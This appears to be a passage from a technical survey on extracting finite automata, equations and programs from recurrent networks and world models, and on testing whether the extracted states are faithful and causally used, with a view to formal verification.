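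Adding an input gives $h' = \tanh(2h + x)$. A single pulse of $x = 3$ moves the state from −0.96 to about 0.80, and once the pulse ends the state settles at 0.96. The network now behaves like a one-bit memory:

| State | No input | Pulse +3 | Pulse −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low (near −0.96) | low | high | low |
| high (near 0.96) | high | high | low |

The table is exact for these three inputs, even if pulses arrive before the state has settled. Every negative $h$ stays negative without input and becomes positive after a pulse of +3, and the same holds for positive $h$ with the signs reversed. If the output is the sign of $h$, grouping latent states by sign is therefore a bisimulation, except at $h = 0$.

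The table is wrong for pulses of +1. One or two in a row leave the network in the low basin, but a third moves it across zero to the high state. The two-state machine can't distinguish the third pulse from the first two because it doesn't record the network's position within the basin. The fixed points are the same in both cases, so they don't determine by themselves which finite machine is correct.

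A constant input also changes the fixed points. Above about $x = 0.53$, the low attractor and the middle point merge and disappear. At $x = 0.54$, only a slow point remains near −0.71, where the state moves by less than 0.004 per update. Starting from the old low state, the network takes roughly 40 updates to reach zero. A search with a threshold of $10^{-5}$ would list this slow point as a memory state, although the network does not stay there permanently.

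### Eight memories in a thousand dimensions

Sussillo and Barak's best-known test was a three-bit memory. They trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs so that each output held the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignored the other two inputs. They then searched for fixed points, starting from 600 states recorded during transitions between memories, and found 26 distinct ones.

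Eight of the trained network's 26 fixed points were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. Three independent copies of the tanh unit would have 27 fixed points, 12 of them with one unstable direction, so the trained network wasn't just three separate switches.

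To test what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak repeated one transition with pulses of increasing size. Larger pulses brought the network's path closer to a saddle, until the path crossed over and settled in the new memory. The saddle is where the network's path turns toward one attractor or the other. The corresponding finite machine has eight states and six kinds of pulse, which gives 24 transitions that flip a bit and 24 that change nothing. The search finds only the fixed points, so one still has to run the network to learn which pulse causes which transition. Nobody proved that the transitions hold for every timing of the pulses.

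The same search was applied to a network of 200 units that generates sine waves at 51 different frequencies, each selected by a constant input. It found a separate fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of the oscillation and with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues at each point predicted the frequency well, so a fixed point can describe motion that never comes near it. However, these points are useless as states of a finite machine because the network never rests at them.

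In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) turned each network's fixed points into a graph and compared the graphs across 2,880 networks per task, covering four recurrent designs, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds. For the three-bit memory task, each fixed point became a node. They started the network 100 times a small distance away from each point, recorded where it went, and used the fractions of runs as edge probabilities. Attractors had only a self-loop, while unstable points led to two or more nearby attractors.

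The graphs were very similar across designs, even though the geometry of the latent states differed considerably. This suggests that the task largely determines the finite structure, which is encouraging for extraction. The comparison excluded the less than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, so it somewhat understates the variation.

A model checker can't use such a graph as a Markov chain, even though it looks like one. The graph's probabilities depend on how the experimenters perturbed the state, and it has no actions because the experimenters set the pulses to zero. A graph for a world model would need transitions for every action, with probabilities that come from the model.

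### When the fixed points form a line

Some tasks require a network to remember a continuous quantity. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve in each network. The network mostly counts good and bad words by moving its state along this line attractor. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it.

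The eigenvalues show how long the count lasts. A deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays with a time constant of

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

steps. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, and the next two had around 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from the beginning to the end.

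No natural finite set of states matches this mechanism. Suppose we divide the line into cells of width 0.1, and a mildly positive word moves the state by 0.04. The word moves some points in a cell into the next cell and keeps others in the same cell, so a sound abstraction must allow both transitions. The abstraction therefore allows a hundred such words in a row to leave the cell unchanged, although the real state would leave the cell after at most three. Narrower cells shorten the possible delay for this word, but the same problem remains for weaker words.

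The line also leaves out part of the computation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of each review and saw accuracy drop by about 4%, which counting alone can't explain. They traced the drop to words such as "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps and change how the network responds to the next words. These excursions didn't show up in the two main directions of variation that the earlier work had plotted. An automaton built only from positions on the line would treat the words in "not bad" independently.

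In the sentiment study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the linearisation at the nearest fixed point to predict one step ahead from the network's true state, and the typical error was around 10% of the state's length. When they ran the linearised version on its own for many steps, the errors accumulated, its path diverged from the network's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the network, so the linear form itself wasn't the main problem. The accumulated errors are a serious weakness for model checking, because the checker follows long paths without correcting them against the network.

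### Training the network and its description together

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed the accumulation of error by changing the training. A switching linear dynamical system follows one of several linear rules at each step and changes between them as it goes. In their version, the rules come from the recurrent network's own Jacobians. A small auxiliary network $E$ takes the current state $a$ and returns an expansion point $e = E(a)$, and the next state is

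$$a' = e + J_h(e)\,(a - e) + J_x(e)\,(x - x^*)$$

Here $J_h$ and $J_x$ are the derivatives of $F$ with respect to state and input, and $x^*$ is a reference input, usually zero. Training minimises four terms: the task error of the original network, the task error of the linear description, the distance between the states of these two models, and the distance that $F$ moves each expansion point. The last term pushes the expansion points towards fixed points. It also removes an ambiguity in the older method, which did not specify which fixed point to use for a given state.

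On the three-bit memory task, with 100 latent dimensions, the trained description approximated the network over whole sequences with much less error than the older method had on single steps. Its expansion points lay near the network's eight fixed points.

Joint training, however, changed the network's fixed points on this task, even when it started from the weights of a trained network. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage, because it favours networks that switch cleanly between linear regimes. But it is a problem for someone who has to verify an existing dynamics model, because joint training produces a different model. The fixed points changed little on their other two tasks, which were choosing which of two noisy inputs to add up and modelling recordings from a monkey's motor system.

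The result isn't a finite model either. $E$ can return a continuum of expansion points, and it sometimes returned a cluster of slightly different points where one would have been enough. Model checking would still require dividing the state space into finitely many parts and bounding the error in each.

### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

If a network uses only linear operations and the ReLU function, the linear rules are exact within each region and no approximation is necessary. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, consider networks of the form

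$$h' = Ah + W\max(h, 0) + b$$

The signs of the $M$ coordinates divide the latent space into $2^M$ regions. In each region the ReLU acts as a diagonal matrix $D$ of zeros and ones, so the only candidate for a fixed point is

$$h^* = (I - A - WD)^{-1}\,b$$

provided that the inverse exists. The candidate is genuine if its signs match the region that $D$ describes. Otherwise it is "virtual", and the program moves to the region where the virtual point lies and solves again. After a limited number of moves it restarts from a random region.

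For negative $h$, the map $h' = 0.5h - \max(h, 0) + 1$ reduces to $0.5h + 1$. The fixed point of this rule is 2, which is virtual because it lies outside the negative region. The program then moves to the positive region, where the rule is $-0.5h + 1$, and finds the genuine fixed point 2/3. The slope there is −0.5, so nearby states approach it while alternating sides.

The same method finds cycles, in which the state returns to its starting point after $k$ steps. An exhaustive search would consider about $2^{Mk}$ combinations of regions. In tests with two dimensions, the number of combinations the program tried grew only linearly with $k$. In constructed networks with one known fixed point, that number grew polynomially or more slowly with $M$ in the realistic cases. Eisenmann and colleagues also applied the method to a network trained on the voltage of a rodent neuron, with six latent dimensions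 and $2^{20}$ linear regions, and identified the neuron's spiking with a stable cycle of 39 steps. This cycle translates directly into 39 states of a finite-state machine, which a search for fixed points alone would miss.

The fixed points that the program finds are exact, but it may miss some. With enough restarts it almost surely finds them all, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough, and stronger guarantees hold only under special conditions on the weights. If the inverse doesn't exist, the network may have a continuous set of fixed points, or it may be at a bifurcation, where a small change in the weights creates or destroys fixed points or changes their stability. In the neuron example, the network had already learned the spiking when a bifurcation during training made it diverge to minus infinity. A finite machine extracted from a dynamics model can therefore become wrong after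 a little more training.

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) uses the linear regions themselves as symbols and separates regions that contain a valid fixed point from those that don't. Under mild conditions each region contains at most one, so a model that reproduces $Q$ distinct fixed points of the original system needs at least $Q$ regions. This bound limits how far the list of symbols can be shortened, but it doesn't determine how many more are needed to describe the motion between fixed points.

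### What the search can miss

Recent studies vary widely in how many starting states they use to search for fixed points. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) starts from 1,000 recorded states in each of two phases of a memory task and keeps the 100 slowest points from each. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each rhythm, the average activity and five small perturbations of it. These may be enough to find the fixed point behind a known rhythm, but they would probably miss an attractor elsewhere. *JEDI* (2026) also varies the threshold, using $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for one fitted to recordings from motor cortex. For safety, the starting states matter most, since a search that starts from ordinary runs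 can miss a crash state that never occurs in them.

Finding every fixed point would still leave the behaviour between them unknown. The usual justification for linearising is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point, one where no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. The neighbourhood where this holds can be very small. The theorem also doesn't cover an ideal line attractor, which is not hyperbolic because a deviation along the line neither grows nor shrinks. Smith and colleagues report that this has rarely caused trouble in practice, but their evidence is that the analyses gave useful explanations, and a safety proof would need more than that.

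Changing inputs are the most serious obstacle to fixed-point analysis of world models, which receive a new action at every step. Each action, if held constant, has its own fixed points, and the network may never settle at any of them before the action changes. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes an extreme case, an image classifier whose internal memory shifts the fixed point at every update. After each update, the state is almost exactly where the previous fixed point was. All the fixed points attract strongly, but so do those of an untrained network of the same design, so their stability is not evidence of learning. Listing these points as memory states would misdescribe the network, because its state keeps moving.

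## Rewriting learned dynamics as equations, rules and programs

A formula or short program for a network's update describes the motion between fixed points as well as the fixed points themselves. Methods that search for one first find a few variables that the network computes with, such as a position or a running count, among the many coordinates of its latent state. They then search for a short expression that gives each variable's next value from the current values and the input. This search depends on having few variables, because the number of candidate expressions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

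### From latent states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated both stages for small recurrent networks that learn tasks on lists of bits or integers, such as adding two binary numbers. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly. It then simplifies the weights. Multiplying the latent state by an invertible matrix does not change the network's behaviour if the weights change to compensate, so MIPS can choose a matrix that makes many weights zero. Finally, it rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer.

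If the task involves integers, the latent states often lie on a regular grid that the network has stretched and shifted. Suppose a one-dimensional network visits the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so $h = 1.5k + 0.2$, where $k$ is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The grid also includes $k = 3$, which does not appear in the recordings, so the extracted program can make predictions for unobserved states.

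If the task involves bits, the states form $2^b$ clusters for $b$ bits. The program tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest code. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

The network's update is now a lookup table. For binary addition, 10,000 latent states formed four clusters, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as the output digit and the carry. The next state depends only on how many ones there are among the carry and the two input digits:

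| Number of ones | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is symbolic regression, a search for the simplest formula that fits a set of values. For bits, a correct formula always exists because the table can be written out row by row. The program looks for a shorter one. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then all expressions of up to six symbols. The resulting code for addition uses the method taught in school, with a carry that equals 1 whenever the total exceeds 1.

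### Which tasks it solved

MIPS, the method developed by Michaud and colleagues, produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The benchmark contains only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures occurred in extraction, not training. Of its 32 successful programs, 19 use only addition, subtraction and constants, so they are among the easiest programs to find by symbolic regression.

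Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for MIPS's failures. Sometimes the latent states almost form a grid, but noise or nonlinearity puts wrong integers in a few entries of the table, so no simple formula fits it exactly. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stores a continuous quantity, so its states form no grid. The search over bit strings may also limit the method. MIPS recovered the parity of the last three bits, which takes eight clusters, but not of the last four, which takes sixteen.

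The second reason is worrying for dynamics models, since positions and speeds are usually continuous. But three of the four physics tasks in the benchmark, all with integer values, did succeed. One was a mass on a spring that receives a push $x$ at each step. The extracted program updates two variables, starting from $a = 64$ and $b = 57$, and computes the position $p$ from the new value of $a$:

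$$a' = a + b - x - 57, \qquad b' = 121 - a, \qquad p' = 64 - a'$$

Eliminating $a$ and $b$ gives

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - p_{t-1} + x_t$$

which is exactly the law behind the training data. The variable $b$ is the previous position plus 57, and no variable holds the speed. The program is correct, but few readers would recognise a spring in it.

### Formulas for the parts of a network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) handled continuous quantities by choosing a network whose structure resembles the physics. They simulated four or eight particles and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One small network within it takes a pair of particles and returns a vector, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and a second small network turns the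 sum into an acceleration, so the messages can play the role of forces.

They then fitted a formula to each small network separately, using a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates expressions and favours short, accurate ones. Fitting the networks separately makes the search much smaller. If two networks each have a billion candidate formulas, fitting them together means considering $10^{18}$ combinations, compared with two billion formulas when they are fitted one at a time.

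The messages had 100 components, and in an ordinarily trained network they bore little relation to the forces. For springs in two dimensions, the true forces explained only 3% of the variation in the messages. Adding a training penalty that pushes unneeded components towards zero raised this to 100%. For charged particles in two dimensions, the figure was only 0.4% with the penalty, but allowing only two components gave 95%. Whether the variables are readable therefore depends heavily on how the network is trained, and there is no reason to expect readable variables in a world model trained without such constraints.

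For the springs, the search returned a formula that, with its constants rounded and a tiny offset dropped, simplifies to

$$\phi \approx (0.6\,\Delta x + 1.4\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in position and $r$ is the distance. This is the force of a spring with rest length 1, measured along one direction.

A longer formula almost always fits better, so one needs a rule for when to stop. Cranmer and colleagues score each formula by how much it lowers the logarithm of the average error, per unit of added complexity:

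$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \log(\text{average error})}{\Delta\,\text{complexity}}$$

To see how this can go wrong, suppose two particles repel each other with an extra force of 5 units when they touch, which happens in one sample out of 1,000. The search returns four formulas, and only the longest includes the contact force.

| Complexity | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | – |
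| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The rule selects the third formula. Its average error is tiny, but it is wrong by about 5 units in every collision, and a safety check depends on predicting collisions accurately.

In their best-known result, which isn't about dynamics, they predicted how much matter surrounds each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. They found a formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To test generalisation, they removed the densest 20% of clumps from the training data and repeated the process.

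| | Average error on training data | Average error on the removed clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

This result is impressive as a description of the universe, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the formula to verify the network. If the two models' average errors differ by 0.053 on the removed clumps, their predictions must differ by at least that much on average, so the formula is more accurate there because it departs from the network's predictions. Part of the difference may come from a final step in which Cranmer and colleagues refit the formula's constants to the data instead of to the network.

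### Models learned from recordings

Other methods skip the trained dynamics model and learn a symbolic model of the environment directly. *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernández Cano, Perroni-Scharf and colleagues, 2025) presents SWMPO, a system that learns a set of small neural models from existing recordings of robot sensor data, one for each kind of dynamics, such as moving through water or over land. In a new environment, it collects more data and builds a finite-state machine that switches between these models. Each state covers a whole region with its own dynamics, so a model checker can't determine the robot's position or speed from the state "water". The neural models inside the states would still need their own abstraction. Hernández Cano and colleagues report that SWMPO matches or beats earlier methods in simulation, but say it needs further work in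 more realistic settings.

*Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) starts from gameplay video. A neural network learns to recognise the recurring images in a game and turns each frame into a grid of symbols. For each symbol, the method then searches for if-then rules that predict the next grid, adding or removing one rule at a time. The rules come from comparing successive frames, since the network only recognises objects.

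On a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost and an 8 × 8 map, two of the four extracted programs were correct. The red ghost correctly chases Pac-Man and turns blue when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, but a blue ghost that gets eaten disappears instead of turning into a pair of eyes. The rule language can't express randomness, timing or the arrival of new objects. When the program ran on its own predictions, it diverged completely from the real game as soon as the blue ghost or the eyes appeared.

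The error measure barely reflected any of this. When predicting one frame ahead on the test video, the rules had an error of 7.06, while an earlier method that had only learned to copy the previous frame had an error of 6.91. There is also no rule for what happens when the red ghost catches Pac-Man, because Goel and colleagues left the player's character without a program. To prove that Pac-Man survives, someone would have to add the losing condition by hand.

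Several systems from 2026 use a language model or a search procedure to write longer programs, again from recordings of the environment. *PatchWorld* (2026) builds a Python program from text transcripts and repairs it using transitions that the program predicted incorrectly. *Mind-Studio* (2026) prompts a language model with the movements of objects in Atari games. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) recovers a program that predicts the next structured description of a scene from the current description and an action. Planning with its programs succeeded 69% of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points above the best earlier code-based method, but did worse than the true physics engine on tasks with a lot of pushing and contact.

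| Method | Extracts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | a trained network's weights and latent states | Python program |
| Cranmer and colleagues | outputs of a trained network's parts | formulas |
| Hernández Cano and colleagues | sensor recordings | state machine that switches between neural models |
| Goel and colleagues | gameplay video | if-then rules |
| *PatchWorld* | text recordings of the environment | Python program |

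One could apply the methods in the last rows to a trained world model by recording its predictions instead of the environment's responses. The resulting program would describe the network only as well as the recordings cover its behavior.

### Is a readable program a verifiable one?

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) claims that writing a world model as code enables "formal verification", and Hunt's MIT thesis (2024) calls symbolic world models "easier to verify" than neural ones. A verification tool can work with explicit rules far more easily than with thousands of weights, but no algorithm can decide every question about arbitrary Python programs. The programs can also be long, and some that *PoE-World* (2025) produced for Atari games exceed 4,000 lines. The word "verification" is also ambiguous. The agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification,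 and Verification* (2026) use "exact replay verification", which tests only the transitions in the recording being replayed.

A checker that explores all states needs bounded variables. The spring program has two integers and no limit on either. If each push is between −1 and 1, well-timed pushes can move the mass up to 7 units from the centre in ten steps. Moving it beyond 100 units takes at least 151 steps, and with more steps the distance can grow without limit. Whether "the mass stays within 100 units" is true therefore depends on the number of steps, which the extracted code fixes at ten. Cranmer and colleagues' inverse-square force grows without limit as two particles approach each other, so the checker would need a minimum distance. Even with bounded variables, there may be too many states to explore. An 8 × 8 grid with 15 possible symbols per cell allows about $10^{75}$ screens.

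The checker also needs the system's possible starting states. The spring program always starts at rest in the centre, so a proof about it covers only that starting state.

Michaud and colleagues meet both requirements for one program, their binary adder. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and added conditions that must hold before, during and after the loop. Dafny proved that the program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. They say the proof covers any binary numbers, but the code requires exactly ten digits.

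This proof relates the program to arithmetic, not to the network it came from. The adder has only 1,048,576 possible pairs, so the network and the program could be compared on all of them in sixteen batches of the size used for testing. With real-valued inputs or an unlimited number of steps, it is impossible to check every case, and small differences can build up. Suppose a network stores a 1 by multiplying it by 0.995 at every step, and rounds its output to the nearest integer. MIPS would round the weight to 1 and produce a program that keeps the 1 forever. The network and the program would agree for 138 steps, but at step 139 the network would output 0. The benchmark's lists of 10 or 20 numbers are too short to reveal this.

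What the checker needs is a bound on the largest one-step difference between program and network, over every state that the network can reach. Call this bound $\varepsilon$, and suppose the program's update never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$. After $n$ steps from the same start, the two differ by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 50$, this bound is 0.01 if $L = 0.9$ and 1.16 if $L = 1.1$. In the second case, if the program's path stays at least 1.2 units from an obstacle for all 50 steps, the network's path can't reach the obstacle but may come within about 0.04 units of it.

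Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Cranmer and colleagues provide such a bound. Test accuracy and average error can't replace it, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst state, including the rare collision in the invented example. Since $\varepsilon$ concerns only one step, the solvers that prove statements about a single evaluation could in principle compute it for a small enough network.

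## Testing whether extracted states are states the network uses

An extracted model is predictive if it gives the same outputs as the network. Its states are decodable if the current state can be computed from the network's latent vector with a simple formula. They are causal if changing the part of the vector that encodes the state changes the network's output in the way the extracted model predicts. Showing that a model is predictive or that its states are decodable is much easier than showing that its states are causal.

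Suppose a driving model's latent state has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. Both equal 1 if the last action was "brake" and 0 otherwise, but the output layer uses only $u$. Grouping latent states by $v$ gives a two-state machine that predicts every output correctly and is trivial to decode. Yet flipping $u$ changes the output and flipping $v$ does not.

If someone had proved that this machine matches the network on every input sequence, the mechanism wouldn't matter for verification. But extraction methods usually compare outputs on sampled inputs, and the main reason to expect agreement on other inputs is that the machine reflects how the network works. If noise or further training makes $u$ and $v$ diverge, the machine will be wrong even though it passed every earlier test.

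### Histories that should be equivalent

If two histories lead to the same state of an automaton, the network should behave the same way after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this by taking pairs of histories that lead to the same true state and looking for a continuation that the network accepts after one but not the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1%. The compression score is the share of pairs with no such continuation. For histories that lead to different states, the paper measures how many of the continuations that distinguish the true states also distinguish them for the network.

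Checking only whether a model's next step is valid isn't enough to show that it tracks the state. In a variant of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They also trained a probe, a simple function that predicts the current intersection from the network's activations.

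| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| shortest paths with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest paths scored very well on the usual measures but treated the members of 90% of the equivalent pairs differently. As a result, it handled detours poorly. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. For the network trained on random walks, 74% of routes were still valid when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

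These experiments compare a network with its environment, but the same test measures an extracted automaton's faithfulness to the network if that automaton replaces the true one. A failed pair then shows that the automaton merges histories that the network distinguishes. The true automaton for the taxi task has about 21 million states, one for each combination of current intersection and destination. A faithful automaton for the shortest-path network would have to split many of these states.

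Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning networks on small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then checking whether inputs in the same state received the same prediction. For the board game Othello, a pretrained transformer scored 0.703 on this measure, while the same architecture starting from random weights scored 0.708. The networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. In a dynamics model, this could hide the difference between two states that allow the same actions now but lead to different outcomes later. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this test is less informative about a fixed model than the compression test.

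### Markovian Circuit Tracing

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states are invisible, and each state emits a visible symbol at random. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. Because the true transition probabilities are known, one can measure exactly how well clustering the network's activations recovers them.

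X trained five networks on each of three versions of the task, which had the same transitions but different symbol probabilities. In the easy version, three of the hidden states each emit one particular symbol 72% to 78% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time. All 15 networks came close to the best possible prediction accuracy.

The extraction sorts activations into four clusters with k-means and matches each cluster to a hidden state using labelled calibration data. It then fixes the clusters and counts the transitions between them on new sequences. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each true row of transition probabilities $p$ and the recovered row $q$, averaged over the four rows:

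$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero if the rows are identical. A matrix with 0.25 in every entry, which contains no information about the transitions, would score 0.367 here.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained network with random weights does almost as well as the trained one, so beating shuffled labels is not strong evidence that the trained network learned the hidden chain. The untrained network probably does well because random weights still pass on the latest symbol, which reveals a lot about the hidden state in this version. Training clearly helps only in the medium version. In the hard version, the recovered matrix is no better than the uninformative one.

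The untrained control shows that training didn't create the structure, but the trained network might still use it. To test this, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed. X also forced a state by replacing the activation with the centre of a cluster, and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the intended hidden state. Both measurements are KL divergences.

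| Version | Change after swap within cluster | Change after swap between clusters | Distance without forcing | Distance after forcing the right state | Distance after forcing a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium versions, the output clearly depends on the cluster, but forcing the right state removes only about half of the distance, so the clusters give partial control at best. In the hard version, a wrong state works as well as the right one, so the improvement does not depend on which state the centre represents. In the easy version, activations in different clusters probably come from sequences with different recent symbols, so the swaps may instead be changing a memory of the latest symbol rather than a hidden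 state.

The networks were very small and trained on artificial data, and k-means was given the correct number of clusters. X intervened in only one layer and did the forcing at only one position in the sequence. The results are more useful as a demonstration of the controls than as evidence about large models.

An untrained network is also a fairly weak control. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text with a planted variable that moves between eight states. A linear probe recovered the state probabilities from this model only slightly better than from a control model that had seen the eight states just as often but hadn't learned how one follows another. The difference was about 0.08 in $R^2$, the share of variation the probe explains.

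### When the network tracks probabilities

Because hidden states are invisible, the best predictor of an HMM keeps a probability for each one. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief. After symbol $x$, the belief $\eta$ becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

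In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. An optimal predictor's beliefs about the current hidden state are points in a triangle, and together they form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced this fractal closely, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In a second process, many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its predictions.

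Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the three-state network. Shai and colleagues had fitted their map by ordinary regression. The weight that regression gives to a principal direction of the activations is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda / n}$$

where $c$ is the direction's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of samples and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda = 0$. A direction with variance $10^{-8}$ and covariance $10^{-7}$ then gets a weight of 10, although the network's state hardly moves along it. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weight drops to about 0.00001.

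The ordinary probe decoded beliefs with about one-fortieth of the penalised probe's squared error. But when Emneby and colleagues used the probes to change the belief, the error in the network's output was 0.214 with the ordinary probe and 0.002 with the penalised one. The network uses a representation of beliefs, but not along the directions the ordinary probe found. They chose the penalty that gave the best interventions, and decoding accuracy alone would not have led them to it.

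Ordinary regression doesn't always fail this way. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it on six open language models that read sequences from 40 HMMs. Inserting the correct belief kept predictions about as good as the unmodified model's, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

The beliefs a network encodes may also differ slightly from the optimal ones. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers for ten million steps each and found that the decoding error fell steadily, roughly as a power law. In one run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off, possibly because the network approaches a nearby solution that it can represent exactly. This would fit the argument in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain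 Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) that attention allows only a restricted form of belief updating. If so, an abstraction built from the optimal equations would describe an ideal predictor better than it describes the network.

### Why cells of beliefs need not form a Markov chain

Suppose a road is either icy or dry and stays that way. At each step, a sensor reports a slip with probability 0.8 if the road is icy and 0.2 if it is dry. The probability of ice starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after one slip and 0.94 after two. Each report without a slip cancels the effect of one slip. We divide the probabilities of ice into two cells, "probably icy" for values above 0.5 and "not" for the rest.

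A vehicle that has just entered the "probably icy" cell has a belief of exactly 0.8. The next report is "no slip" with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and that report would move the vehicle back out of the cell. If the vehicle stays for one step, its belief rises to 0.94, and no single report can move it out. The probability of leaving on the next step is therefore 0.32 or 0, depending on when the vehicle entered, but a Markov chain on the two cells allows only one value. Counting transitions would give some average of the two. An interval from 0 to 0.32 would be sound but loose.

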